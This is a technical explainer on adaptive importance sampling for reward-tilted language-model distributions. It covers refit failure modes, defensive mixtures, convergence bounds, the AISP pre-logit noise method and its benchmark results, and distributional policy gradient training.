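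Whether a proposal is close enough to the target depends on the total mismatch that remains after the last refit. In the two-peak example of Cappé and colleagues, a single normal distribution was the wrong shape but still had an ESS of 27% of N, which is good enough for most purposes. On long sequences, a much smaller mismatch can make importance sampling fail if it recurs at every token, as in the earlier heads-and-tails example. If even the best proposal in the family has such a mismatch, more rounds won't remove it.

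## What can go wrong when the proposal adapts?

Adaptive importance sampling can settle on a proposal that misses part of the target while its weights look almost perfect. Each refit is an importance-sampling estimate, so it is least reliable when the proposal is poor, which is when it is most needed. Several safeguards reduce the risk, but they all depend on some sample eventually reaching the missed region.

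### How one bad round leads to another

The four-response example shows the failure. Suppose the proposal has an adjustable probability for each response, and the first batch is the typical one of 100 draws, which has no D. The refit sets each probability to that response's weighted fraction of the batch, which is 32% for A, 32% for B, 36% for C and zero for D. In the next round the ESS rises from 7% of N to over 99%, but the estimate of Z is about 2.7 instead of 3.7, because the proposal can never again draw D, which has 27% of the target probability.

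A normal proposal can become far too narrow, even though it gives every region positive probability. With normal rewards, s = 1 and β = 4, the target has mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the refit adjusts both the proposal's mean and its standard deviation. In 1,000 draws from the base model, the highest reward is about 3.2, and a handful of samples near it carry most of the weight. The new proposal therefore has mean and standard deviation of roughly 2.7 and 0.5. It is closer to the target, but ρ is now infinite because the proposal has less than half the target's variance.

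The next few rounds can repair this in one dimension, but they may not in ten. El-Laham, Elvira and Bugallo (2018) demonstrated the ten-dimensional failure in *Robust Covariance Adaptation in Adaptive Importance Sampling*, using a normal target centred at 10 in every coordinate and a proposal that started at zero with a standard deviation of 2. With 500 samples per round, the basic method shrank the proposal almost to a single point, far from the target. If only k samples have appreciable weight, the weighted covariance matrix has rank at most k, so with fewer than ten such samples the new proposal has no spread in some direction. All later samples then land in the same small region.

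A narrow proposal also makes the next refit harder. Beh, Morio and Simatos (2025), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, studied normal proposals in d dimensions for a base distribution with variance 1 in every direction. If λ is the proposal's smallest variance, the estimated covariance is accurate once the number of samples grows faster than about d^(1/λ), and in some cases that many are needed. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions when λ = 0.5 and 100 million when λ = 0.25.

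The theorem assumes that the event of interest is not rare, but the paper's simulations of rare events fit the same pattern. With 5,000 to 10,000 samples per round in 100 to 334 dimensions, the standard cross-entropy method either did not converge or ended with an error close to 100%. When a round's proposal was too narrow in one direction, the next covariance estimate tended to be far too large in another. Adjusting the variance only along the direction of the current mean gave satisfactory results on two of the three test problems.

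Using many proposals helps only if they spread out. Mousavi and Elvira started 50 proposals in the same place on their five-peak target. After 40 rounds, standard adaptation had reached 3.6 peaks on average, with an ESS of 62% of the sample count. A second version relocated 40% of the proposals whenever the effective number of proposals fell below 2.5. It reached 4.9 peaks and cut the mean squared error from 46 to 2.9, although its ESS was almost the same, at 60%.

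The choice of resampling method affects how well proposals spread out. Elvira, Chouzenoux and Akyildiz (2024), in *A Proximal Newton Adaptive Importance Sampler*, explain that resampling from all the samples together converges faster but loses diversity. Keeping one sample from each proposal preserves diversity but leaves some proposals in regions that hardly matter. They resample from all the samples every fifth round and keep one per proposal in the other rounds.

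*Monte-Carlo acceleration* (2017), a paper on failures of industrial systems, states that the cross-entropy method has to start from a sample that contains every type of failure. For a language model, the starting sample would have to contain every distinct kind of high-reward response, and nobody can list those kinds in advance.

### What should the refit minimise?

The usual objective is KL(π ‖ q), but one could also minimise KL(q ‖ π) or the chi-squared divergence. These objectives differ greatly in how much they penalise a proposal that misses a region of the target. In the table, the proposal's probability of D varies, while A, B and C stay equally likely.

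| Probability of D under q | KL(q ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ q) | χ²(π ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.31 | 1.28 | 73 |
| 0.000001 | 0.32 | 3.15 | 73,000 |
| 0 | 0.32 | infinite | infinite |

KL(q ‖ π) averages over responses from q, so it hardly changes once D is rare among them. If q misses a region with target probability m and matches the target's proportions everywhere else, this divergence is exactly log[1/(1 − m)], so missing half of the target adds only 0.69 nats. But the divergence is easy to estimate, because the samples already come from q and need no weights, and the unknown Z only adds a constant. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises this divergence, which may help explain why a trained model can produce only one kind of high-reward answer.

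KL(π ‖ q) grows without limit as q's probability of D approaches zero, but it has to be estimated from weighted samples, and a batch without D leaves D out of the estimate. The refit that set D's probability to zero therefore minimised the estimated KL(π ‖ q), even though the true divergence of the resulting proposal is infinite.

The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL(π ‖ q) to thin tails in the proposal. Li and colleagues give the example of a normal proposal with the same mean as its target and half the variance. KL(π ‖ q) is only 0.15 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is infinite.

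It is also the hardest of the three to estimate, because it depends on squared weights. When the base model is the proposal, the squared unnormalised weight is exp(2β r), so estimating its average at tilt β is exactly as hard as estimating Z at tilt 2β. For normal rewards with s = 1 and β = 2, estimating Z with a relative error of 10% takes about 5,400 samples, while estimating the average squared weight with the same relative error takes about 890 million. *Convergence rates for optimised adaptive importance samplers* (Akyildiz and Míguez, 2019) minimises this divergence with gradient steps, and the noise in the estimated gradients depends on fourth powers of the weights.

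KL(π ‖ q) and the chi-squared divergence are both convex in the parameters of an exponential family, so neither has poor local minima there. Cappé and colleagues note that KL(π ‖ q) is generally not convex for a mixture with adjustable components. A refit can then get stuck in a poor local minimum even with perfect estimates.

### Mixing in a fixed broad component

One safeguard is to reserve a share δ of the draws for a broad distribution g that never adapts:

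q_δ(y) = (1 − δ) q(y) + δ g(y).

The weight then cannot exceed π(y)/(δ g(y)), however bad the refit is. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) credits Hesterberg with the "defensive mixture", which uses the original distribution as g, and Owen and Zhou with safe mixture sampling. For a reward tilt, the original distribution is the base model, so using it as g limits the unnormalised weight to at most exp(β r(y))/δ.

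This protection increases ρ by at most a factor of 1/(1 − δ), because q_δ is at least (1 − δ)q everywhere. For δ = 0.1, the increase is at most about 11%.

However, how well it works depends on how well g covers the missing region. If we mix 10% of the base model into the failed four-response proposal, D appears once in 10,000 draws on average, with an unnormalised weight of 10,000. If we mix in 10% of a uniform distribution instead, D appears once in 40 draws, with a weight of 40. A batch of 100 draws would include D 92% of the time, and the next refit could correct the mistake. For text, a uniform distribution over token sequences produces almost nothing but gibberish, so the base model is the natural choice for g. Responses that are rare under the base model therefore remain hard to find.

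With a language model, the choice between q and g should be made once per response. Mixing the two models' next-token probabilities at every step guarantees only that ρ rises by at most a factor of (1 − δ)^(−T), which is about 38,000 for δ = 0.1 and 100 tokens.

The share can also change over time. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) starts with a heavy-tailed component for broad coverage and gradually reduces its share, because a large share lowers the ESS. In *Safe adaptive importance sampling*, Delyon and Portier (2019) combine a heavy-tailed component with a smoothed version of the earlier samples. They prove that if the heavy-tailed share goes to zero slowly enough, the estimate eventually has the same variance as with the best possible proposal.

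Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, derive bounds for finite samples instead. These treat the error from learning the proposal separately from the error of the final average, which shrinks like one over the square root of the final sample size. A larger δ keeps the weights stable but moves the proposal further from the target.

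### Weighting by all past proposals

The recomputed weights of Cornuet and colleagues, which divide by the average of all the proposals so far, offer similar protection. The average always includes the first proposal q₁, so no weight can exceed

π(y)/q₁(y) × (N₁ + … + N_J)/N₁.

If q₁ was broad, a later proposal that is too narrow cannot produce extreme weights. But recomputing the weights does not broaden the later proposals, so it does not help find new regions.

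The extra evaluations take a lot of storage and computation for a language model, because they require keeping every earlier version of the model and running it on every response. Elvira and Martino describe a variant that needs fewer evaluations. It divides the proposals into groups and averages only within each group. In some examples, it reduces the variance about as much as averaging over all the proposals.

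Recomputing the weights also introduces bias when the proposals adapt, because an early sample's weight then depends on later proposals, which depend on the sample itself. An ordinary weight uses only the proposal that produced the sample. That proposal depends on earlier samples, so the rounds are not independent. But each new weight still averages 1 given everything that came before, which keeps the plain estimator unbiased.

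A coin example with two draws shows the effect. The target and the first proposal are both fair coins, so each weight should average 1. After the first flip, the second proposal assigns probability 0.9 to the side that came up.

- With ordinary weights, the first flip has weight 1. The second has weight 0.5/0.9 with probability 0.9 and 0.5/0.1 with probability 0.1, which also averages 1.
- With recomputed weights, the average proposal gives the first side 0.7 and the other side 0.3. The first flip always has weight 0.5/0.7, and the mean weight of the two flips averages only 0.76.

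The second proposal gives more probability to the outcome of the first flip, which always lowers that flip's weight. Real refits use many samples, so each sample has much less influence and the bias is smaller. Delyon and Portier state that, for this reason, their convergence proof does not cover recomputed weights.

### Truncating or flattening the weights

Truncation replaces each weight w with min(w, τ), so that no single sample can dominate. In the four-response example, suppose a batch of 100 includes one D. The ordinary refit gives D a probability of 78%. Capping the unnormalised weights at 100 lowers this to 26%, close to the correct 27%.

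The cap happens to suit this batch, but in the long run, capped weights from the base model give D only 3.6% of the target probability and put Z at 2.8. More samples do not correct either number unless the cap rises with N. Truncation is therefore safer for choosing the next proposal, where a rough answer is enough, than for the final estimate. It also does not help with a batch that lacks D.

El-Laham and colleagues compared two ways of transforming the weights:

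- **Clipping** lowers the k largest weights to the value of the kth largest, which guarantees an ESS of at least k. It also erases any information about which of those k samples is best.
- **Tempering** raises every weight to the power 1/γ, with γ ≥ 1. This preserves their order.

Tempering is equivalent to choosing an easier target. For a sample from q, the weight w^(1/γ) is correct for a target proportional to q^(1 − 1/γ) π^(1/γ), which lies between q and π. When q is the base model, this target is the reward tilt with β divided by γ, so tempering is a smaller step of the kind described in the previous section.

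In the ten-dimensional test, El-Laham and colleagues used the original weights for the proposal's mean and transformed weights for its covariance whenever the ESS was below 50. The KL divergence reached its minimum after about 40 rounds with tempering and 170 with clipping. An older method that also used clipped weights for the mean stayed far from the target. Strong flattening slows adaptation, because nearly equal weights lead to a proposal much like the last one.

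*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) applies a similar rule. It uses the ordinary covariance update only if the ESS is more than half the number of samples assigned to a proposal. In higher dimensions, it also shrinks the estimated covariance to stabilise it.

### Keeping the final samples separate

The simplest way to avoid bias from adaptation is to fix the proposal after adapting it, then draw a new batch for the estimate. Given the fixed proposal, this is ordinary importance sampling and the plain estimator is unbiased, but the adaptation samples are not used in the estimate. Akyildiz and Míguez use separate batches for adapting and estimating in one version of their method, and note that only the last round needs an estimation batch.

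Keeping all the rounds uses more of the data, but the early ones can be very poor. Delyon and Portier suggest weighting each round in inverse proportion to its average of (w − 1)². They use the true mean, 1, because using the observed mean could give the worst round the most influence. Under a poor proposal, all the observed values of w may be close to zero, so they vary little around their own mean. With a tilted language model, w is known only up to Z, so this method needs a good separate estimate of Z.

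A separate final batch cannot reveal a missing region either. After the failed refit in the four-response example, a million new draws would give 2.7 for Z, with a very small estimated error.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Delyon and Portier prove that, as the total number of samples n grows, the plain estimator's error multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution with the same variance as if one had used the best proposal in the family from the beginning. The batches do not have to grow, because the poor early samples become a negligible share of the total.

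The theorem has three main conditions:

- The parameters stay within a closed and bounded set, and a single proposal in that set is the best.
- Every proposal in the set, including the worst, satisfies certain bounds on its weights. This excludes normal proposals that are too narrow, like the one with a standard deviation of 0.5.
- Each refit finds the exact minimum of its objective over all the samples so far.

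The last condition is realistic for a weighted mean but not for a neural network. The simulations had at most 16 dimensions and used heavy-tailed Student distributions as proposals, with only the mean adapting.

The bounds of Akyildiz and Míguez include the number of rounds t as well as the number of samples N per round. For an exponential family, exact gradients and any f between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimator after t rounds is at most

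(4/N) × (ρ* + D²/(2γt)).

Here ρ* is the smallest ρ in the family, D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, and γ is the step size. More rounds reduce only the second term, so lowering the floor of 4ρ*/N requires a larger N or a better family. With estimated gradients, the part that depends on t shrinks like 1/√t instead.

The constants in the bound can be enormous. For the normal rewards with s = 1 and β = 4, let the proposal have an adjustable mean between 0 and 4 and a fixed standard deviation of 1. The largest curvature of ρ is then about 590 million, and the theorem requires γ to be at most one over that number. With γ that small, the second term takes nearly five billion rounds to fall to 1. The bound is loose, but even with exact gradients, it would take about 30 million rounds to bring the mean within 1 of the target's. Larger steps near the target would be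 faster, and the staged tilt in the previous section needed only a few rounds, but this theorem covers neither.

Neither theorem guarantees a good result after a few rounds in a very large space. Delyon and Portier give no sample size at which their limit becomes accurate, and the constants in Akyildiz and Míguez's theorem can grow exponentially with the distance to the target. Both theorems also define success relative to the best proposal in the family, which may itself be poor.

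Even after successful adaptation, the final batch must be large enough for the estimate to be accurate. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an exact condition that sharpens the KL threshold of Chatterjee and Diaconis. Over a series of ever harder problems, the ratio of the estimate to the true value converges to 1 if and only if w(y)/N goes to zero in probability for responses y drawn from the target. They state this for the probability of an event, but the proof carries over to Z. N must therefore be far larger than the weight of almost every response drawn from the target. If the adapted proposal still differs from the target at each token by as little as the fair coin differs from the 55% coin, typical weights at 8,000 tokens are around 10¹⁷.

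## Can the proposal be adapted while the model answers?

A proposal can adapt to a single prompt, without any training, if the aim is to find a response with a high reward. Kanai and colleagues' method, AISP (adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits), draws batches of complete responses to the prompt and shifts the proposal after each batch. With the same number of samples, it usually finds higher rewards than best-of-N sampling. But at the settings that work best, its responses do not follow the reward-tilted distribution.

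### Noise in the last hidden vector

To choose a token, a language model first computes a vector z_t, called the pre-logit, from the prompt and the tokens so far. The last layer turns z_t into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities. AISP keeps the model's weights fixed. At each position, it adds a random vector v_t to z_t and then takes the token with the highest score. Each v_t comes from a normal distribution with an adjustable mean u_t and a fixed variance σ² in every coordinate.

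Let V be the list of all the noise vectors for one response. Since AISP always takes the highest-scoring token, V determines the response y(V) and its reward. Let p₀ be the distribution of V when all the means are zero, and q_U the distribution with means U. AISP starts from the objective

(average of r(y(V)) under q_U) − λ KL(q_U ‖ p₀),

in which the KL divergence is the sum of |u_t|²/(2σ²) over all positions. This is the KL-penalised reward J(q) with V in place of y. The same algebra shows that the best distribution of any shape is

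π₀(V) = p₀(V) exp(β r(y(V))) / Z₀.

In general π₀ is not a normal distribution, so AISP looks for the means that minimise KL(π₀ ‖ q_U). By moment matching, the best u_t is the average of v_t under π₀. If the samples come from a proposal with means û_t, the ratio of the two normal densities gives the weight

w̃(V) = exp(β r(y(V)) − Σ û_t · v_t / σ²),

up to a factor that is the same for every sample. The second term lowers the weight of noise that points in the direction of the current means, which corrects for the proposal's shift away from p₀. Each new mean is the weighted average of the sampled noise at that position,

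new û_t = Σ w̃(Vᵢ) v_t,ᵢ / Σ w̃(Vᵢ).

### The origin in path-integral control

These formulas come from control engineering. Path-integral control deals with systems where noise enters through the same channel as the controls, such as a car whose wheels follow the steering commands imprecisely. The aim is to minimize a loss plus a penalty on steering that grows with the square of the control. *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* (Kappen and Ruiz, 2015) shows that this penalty equals the KL divergence between the system's path distributions with and without control. The best distribution over paths is therefore a tilted one, with the negative loss as the reward. The best control is the current control plus a weighted average of the noise.

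The best control is also the best proposal, because it makes all the weights equal. *Path Integral Control and State Dependent Feedback* (2014) bounds the variance of the weights for imperfect controls, and this variance shrinks as the control approaches the optimum. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) applies the idea to designing samplers in general.

The perfect control depends on the state as well as the time. Kappen and Ruiz compute it from the average exponentiated negative cost over all continuations from the current state. For a language model, this average is the look-ahead factor h, which depends on all the tokens so far. AISP's û_t depends only on the position, so it pushes the 40th token in the same direction whatever the first 39 tokens were. Even the best values of û_t therefore generally leave the weights unequal. Kappen and Ruiz call such fixed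 plans clearly suboptimal in general and warn that they fail for unstable systems.

Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, got around this by replanning constantly. Their software drove a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps. Forty times a second, it could simulate about 1,200 noisy versions of the next 2.5 seconds and take a weighted average of their noise. It then carried out only the first command and planned again from the car's new position. AISP uses the same averaging but doesn't replan, because committing to the first few tokens would make the responses less diverse.

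Williams and colleagues also explain why they minimise KL(π₀ ‖ q_U), which gives the simple average. Maximising the penalised objective over the means amounts to minimising KL(q_U ‖ π₀), a non-convex problem that needs a step size that is hard to tune in real time. The objective AISP optimises therefore differs from its stated one, and the two are sure to have the same solution only if π₀ is in the family.

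As a safeguard, they also generated fewer than 1% of the simulated paths without using the current plan, so that the car could recover if a bump made the plan useless. These paths work like the fixed broad component in a defensive mixture. AISP, by contrast, draws every sample from the current proposal.

### One round with 32 samples

The main experiments used 32 rounds of 32 samples and responses of up to 128 tokens. For Llama-3-8B with a reward model called UltraRM, tuning on one of the datasets chose λ = 0.3 and σ² = 0.5. The first round then goes as follows, with invented rewards:

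1. Draw 32 lists of noise vectors. All the means start at zero.
2. Generate one response from each list, always taking the highest-scoring token.
3. Score the responses. Suppose the best three get −4.0, −4.3 and −4.9, and the other 29 get −7 or less.
4. Compute the weights. With zero means, only the rewards count, so a difference of 0.3 changes the weight by a factor of e. The top three responses get about 70%, 26% and 4% of the weight, and the ESS is 1.8.
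5. Set each new mean to 0.70 times the best response's noise at that position, plus 0.26 times the second's and 0.04 times the third's.

The second batch adds fresh noise to these means, so its responses tend to resemble the best ones from the first. After the last round, AISP returns the response with the highest reward among all 1,024 across all rounds.

### Results against best-of-1,024

Kanai and colleagues tested three base models on 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They compared AISP with two kinds of best-of-1,024 sampling. One used standard top-p sampling, which leaves out improbable tokens. The other used AISP's noise with the means fixed at zero. The table gives mean rewards, where higher is better.

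| Base model, guiding reward model | SHP: usual | SHP: noise | SHP: AISP | HH: usual | HH: noise | HH: AISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraRM | −2.38 | −2.30 | −1.39 | −2.62 | −2.60 | −2.45 |
| Vicuna-7B, UltraRM | −1.78 | −1.94 | −1.46 | −3.08 | −3.02 | −2.86 |
| Gemma-3-4B, UltraRM | −3.43 | −3.29 | −2.39 | −2.60 | −2.35 | −2.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, Eurus | −6.42 | −7.22 | −6.17 | −5.02 | −4.91 | −4.96 |
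| Vicuna-7B, Eurus | −3.83 | −4.09 | −3.72 | −3.71 | −3.77 | −3.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B, Eurus | −6.45 | −6.30 | −5.78 | −4.82 | −4.84 | −4.80 |

AISP came first in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but several of the margins were tiny. Kanai and colleagues describe the largest improvement as about 40%, but a percentage means little when the score's zero is arbitrary.

UltraRM computed the final scores in every row, even where Eurus, another reward model, guided the search. AISP's average lead over the usual best-of-1,024 was 0.53 when UltraRM also guided the search and 0.20 when Eurus did. Part of the larger lead may therefore come from fitting UltraRM's quirks, though the two sets of runs also differ in other ways.

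GPT-4 judged the responses more independently. In three trials of 100 pairs per setting, AISP won more often than the usual best-of-1,024 in nine of the 12 settings, lost more often in one, and tied in two. For Llama-3-8B with UltraRM, AISP won 51.3% to 42.0% on SHP and tied at 41.0% on HH-RLHF. Averaged over all settings, AISP's win rate was five percentage points higher. Only two of the individual leads, both for Gemma on SHP, are more than two standard errors from zero, even if all 300 comparisons per setting are treated as independent.

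With Llama-3-8B, AISP also scored higher on other tasks, though the size of the lead varied:

- On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, AISP solved 41.4% and best-of-1,024 solved 34.1%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens instead of 128, the figures were 43.9% and 39.0%.
- On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores were 67.5% and 66.0%.
- On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, they were nearly equal on one measure (0.426 and 0.424) and further apart on another (0.479 and 0.458).

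With half as many rounds, the advantage mostly disappeared. AISP with 16 rounds beat best-of-512 in seven of 12 settings, tied in two and lost in three. In a separate test on 100 prompts, AISP started behind best-of-N and overtook it in later rounds, as one would expect if the early batches mainly serve to move the proposal. The runs with 512 and 1,024 samples may not be comparable, though, because best-of-N for Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF went from −5.07 to −2.62 between them, far more than doubling N would normally achieve.

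AISP also scored much higher than RE-Control, an earlier method that adds a control vector at the same place in the model. RE-Control scored −9.28 on SHP with Llama-3-8B and UltraRM. It needs a trained value function, whose original version used data from 349,000 prompts.

### Running time

The weighting adds almost no time. On one A100 GPU, a round of 32 responses took 7.75 seconds with AISP, compared with 7.68 seconds for best-of-32. The disadvantage is that AISP's rounds have to run one after another. At that speed, 32 rounds take a little over four minutes per prompt, while best-of-1,024 can generate all its responses at once with enough GPUs.

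When there are many prompts to answer, AISP can instead process several together, with fewer samples per prompt in each round. With four prompts and eight samples each, it took 9.35 seconds per prompt, compared with 6.83 for best-of-32, because every batch had to wait for its longest prompt. Grouping prompts of similar length reduced AISP's time to 7.38 seconds. In a test with 128 samples per prompt, batched AISP could beat best-of-128 with as few as four samples per round.

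### How the tilt accumulates

AISP does not use the exact weight derived above. It multiplies the correction term by 1 − α:

w̃(V) = exp(β r(y(V)) − (1 − α) Σ û_t · v_t / σ²).

Williams and colleagues introduced α for the car. It replaces p₀ with a normal distribution centred at α times the current means, so the penalty applies to moving away from that point. At α = 0 the reference is the uncontrolled system, and at α = 1 it is the previous plan, which keeps the driving smooth. There is no reason to keep a car close to what it would do with nobody steering, but there is a reason to keep a language model close to p₀, because p₀ stands in for the base model.

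Kanai and colleagues searched only values of α from 0.99 upwards, choosing the settings that gave the highest rewards on ten training prompts. The selected values were 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999, which nearly remove the correction. At α = 1 it disappears, and each sample from the current proposal q gets the weight exp(β r), so the round aims at

q(V) exp(β r(y(V))) / (a constant).

The next round tilts the result again. If every refit were exact, the proposal after k refits would be proportional to p₀(V) exp(kβ r(y(V))). The tilt strength, and therefore the target, would then depend on the number of rounds. The staged tilt described earlier stops at the chosen β because its weights always include the base model's probability.

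For other values of α, the calculation is simple if the reward is a linear function of the noise. Tilting by β then adds a fixed vector b to the means, and each refit turns û into αû + b. After k refits the means are (1 + α + … + α^(k−1)) b, which are the correct means for a tilt of β(1 − α^k)/(1 − α). The last of the 32 batches comes after 31 refits.

| α | Tilt in the last batch | Limit with more rounds |
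|---|---|---|
| 0 | β | β |
| 0.5 | 2.0β | 2β |
| 0.99 | 26.8β | 100β |
| 0.999 | 30.5β | 1,000β |
| 0.9999 | 31.0β | 10,000β |
| 1 | 31β | none |

With λ = 0.3, β is 3.3, and 31β is about 103. A batch of 32 is too small for a tilt this strong, because its best reward is typically only about two standard deviations above its average. In practice, each round moves roughly as far as its best few samples allow. The nominal λ is therefore a poor guide to how far the final responses are from the base model, and the number of rounds matters more.

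### Estimating half a million means

Llama-3-8B's pre-logits have 4,096 coordinates, so if the noise covers all 128 tokens of a response, AISP has to estimate 524,288 means from 32 samples. The car's plan had 100 steps with two controls each, so Williams and colleagues estimated 200 means from about 1,200 samples.

Almost all of the estimated mean in the example is sampling error. In this many dimensions, with σ² = 0.5, every sampled list of noise vectors has a length close to σ√524,288 = 512, and any two are nearly at right angles. Their weighted mean, with an ESS of 1.8, therefore has a length of about 385. The true mean under π₀ can't be longer than σ√(2K), where K = KL(π₀ ‖ p₀) is at most β times the increase in mean reward. Even an increase of 10 points would limit K to 33 nats and the length to 5.8.

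The shifted distribution is a far worse proposal for π₀ than the one AISP started with. The KL divergence of π₀ from the shifted distribution is more than 140,000 nats, compared with at most 33 before the refit. In the second round, the correction term in the exact log-weight would have a standard deviation of 544, while one point of reward changes the log-weight by only 3.3. A single sample would get nearly all the weight, almost regardless of its reward.

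Multiplying the term by 1 − α makes it manageable. Its standard deviation is 5.4 at α = 0.99, equivalent to 1.6 points of reward, and 0.05 at α = 0.9999. This may largely explain why rewards tended to rise with α when Kanai and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 0.9999. They attribute the poor results at low α to an overly severe penalty for leaving the base model. The calculation suggests that the penalty also adds enough noise to obscure the rewards.

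AISP can still improve the responses because the error consists of the noise that produced the best responses so far, and adding fresh noise to it explores similar responses. This local search does not need an accurate estimate of the average under π₀. The success with four samples per round fits this explanation, since four samples could not determine half a million means.

Averaging over more than one good sample still seems to help. *Path integral control of open quantum systems* (2024) notes that one sample dominates the batch when λ is low. Kanai and colleagues found that the average reward of AISP's batches did not rise over the rounds when λ was small, which they took as a sign that the adaptation was not working well. AISP's best response still beat best-of-N at every λ they tried.

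AISP never adapts the variance σ², so the choice of its value also matters. Rewards stopped improving early when σ² was small and became somewhat unstable when it was large. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) describes the same problem in machines with little natural noise, where shifting only the mean explores too little, and adapts the variance as well.

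### Which distribution do the responses follow?

Even with α = 0 and unlimited samples, AISP would aim at a different distribution from π. Let p̃(y) be the probability that noise with zero means leads to response y. Adding up π₀ over all the noise that produces y gives

p̃(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z₀,

which is a tilt of p̃ instead of the base model p. In the base model, the pre-logit is fixed once the preceding tokens are known, and the randomness comes from drawing the token. AISP moves the randomness into the pre-logit and removes it from the draw. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the noise changes the difference between their scores by a standard deviation of 0.7. The second token then comes out on top only about 0.1% of the time.

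Kanai and colleagues defend the normal distribution by pointing out that a softmax output layer follows if the pre-logits preceding any given token are normally distributed. That assumption concerns how pre-logits vary across contexts, so it does not show that adding normal noise in one context reproduces the model's probabilities. Their better evidence is that best-of-1,024 with this noise scored about as well as the usual best-of-1,024 in most settings, so p̃ is at least a good source of candidates. They also found that drawing tokens at random in AISP made the results worse.

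Returning the best of 1,024 responses at the end selects for reward on top of the accumulated tilt, and it discards the weights needed to estimate an average under π. This suits someone who wants one good answer and trusts the reward model, but it doesn't help estimate, for example, how often the tilted model would produce a threat. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also works on one prompt at a time without changing the model, but it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample approximately from the tilted distribution itself. The approximation improves with more compute.

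### How far the responses move from the base model

Kanai and colleagues suggest raising λ or lowering α when the reward model is unreliable, and they measured the effect on 100 SHP prompts.

| λ | α | KL divergence from the base model, in nats | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 140.9 | −2.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.9999 | 90.6 | −2.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.9999 | 19.3 | −2.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 18.9 | −2.75 |
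| 10.0 | 0.99 | 2.98 | −3.37 |

Reducing λ from 1.0 to 0.1 increased the divergence sevenfold without raising the reward, so a user with any doubt about the reward model should prefer the larger λ. The AISP paper reports no divergence for best-of-N because its next-token distribution is hard to define, but for whole responses the known bound puts best-of-1,024 at most 5.9 nats from the distribution it draws from. AISP's higher rewards thus seem to come at least partly from moving further away than best-of-N does.

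Kanai and colleagues computed the KL figures for a different procedure from the one AISP runs. They added the final means to the pre-logits without noise, drew one response per prompt by random sampling, and averaged the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. AISP adds noise, decodes greedily and keeps the best of 1,024 responses. The figures are therefore useful for comparing settings, but they don't measure how far AISP's output is from the base model.

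Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes less efficient when the optimal noise distribution is far from normal, and that their proposal does not fully capture correlations between positions. For example, if two good responses need opposite shifts at the same token, the shifts average to zero. They suggest extending the method with control methods that handle several peaks or correlated noise. They also argue that importance sampling converges to the mean of the optimal distribution as the number of samples grows, but this holds for π₀ only when α = 0. When α is close to 1, a larger batch would give a more accurate estimate of the mean of a much more strongly tilted distribution.

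## How is a language model trained to be a better proposal?

Training a language model as a proposal uses the same loop of drawing, weighting and refitting as before. A neural network now defines the family of proposals, and each refit adjusts its parameters only slightly, to make heavily weighted responses more probable. AISP starts again for every prompt, but training changes the model permanently, so one training run can serve many prompts. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) introduced the method as distributional policy gradient.

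### The update

Let q_θ be the model in training and q the model that draws the samples, which may be an earlier copy. As in the earlier refits, the aim is to minimise KL(π ‖ q_θ) over the parameters θ. Multiplying and dividing each term of its gradient by q(y) gives

−Σ π(y) ∇ log q_θ(y) = −(average of w(y) ∇ log q_θ(y) under q).

This is importance sampling applied to a gradient. Since w̃ = Z × w, using the unnormalised weights only changes the size of the step. Gradient descent on a batch of N samples is therefore

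θ ← θ + (η/N) Σ w̃(yᵢ) ∇ log q_θ(yᵢ),

where η is a small step size. The vector ∇ log q_θ(yᵢ) points in the direction that makes yᵢ more probable. Each update is thus one small step towards the full refit.

Small steps help with the failure in the four-response example, where a batch without D led to a refit that permanently ruled D out. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per response and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A typical batch of 100 without D lowers D's score by only 0.0028η, and a batch with one D raises it by about 10η. Averaged over many batches, each score moves in proportion to π − q_θ, the right direction. But D appears in only about one batch in ten, so individual steps are very noisy.

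Ordinary policy-gradient training uses the same formula with the reward in place of the weight, and pushes the model towards responses with the highest reward. Distributional policy gradient doesn't maximise the average weight in the same way, because that average is Z for any proposal that covers the target.

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) reduces the noise by subtracting Z from every weight. When the samples come from q_θ itself, this leaves the average step unchanged, because ∇ log q_θ averages to zero under q_θ. For example, when training has succeeded and q_θ = π, every w̃ equals Z, so the corrected step is exactly zero, while the original step is pure noise. If an older model q drew the samples, the term to subtract is Z q_θ(y)/q(y).

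They tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to use the word "amazing". With the correction and batches of 256, half of the model's texts contained the word after one million samples. Without the correction, the model never reached half at that batch size. Larger batches needed more samples even with the correction, and batches of 2,048 needed four million.

### When to replace the sampling model

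Parshakova and colleagues first drew every batch from the latest q_θ. Training had difficulty converging, probably in part because the sampling distribution kept changing. They then sampled from a fixed q and replaced it with q_θ only when q_θ predicted held-out sequences better than q did.

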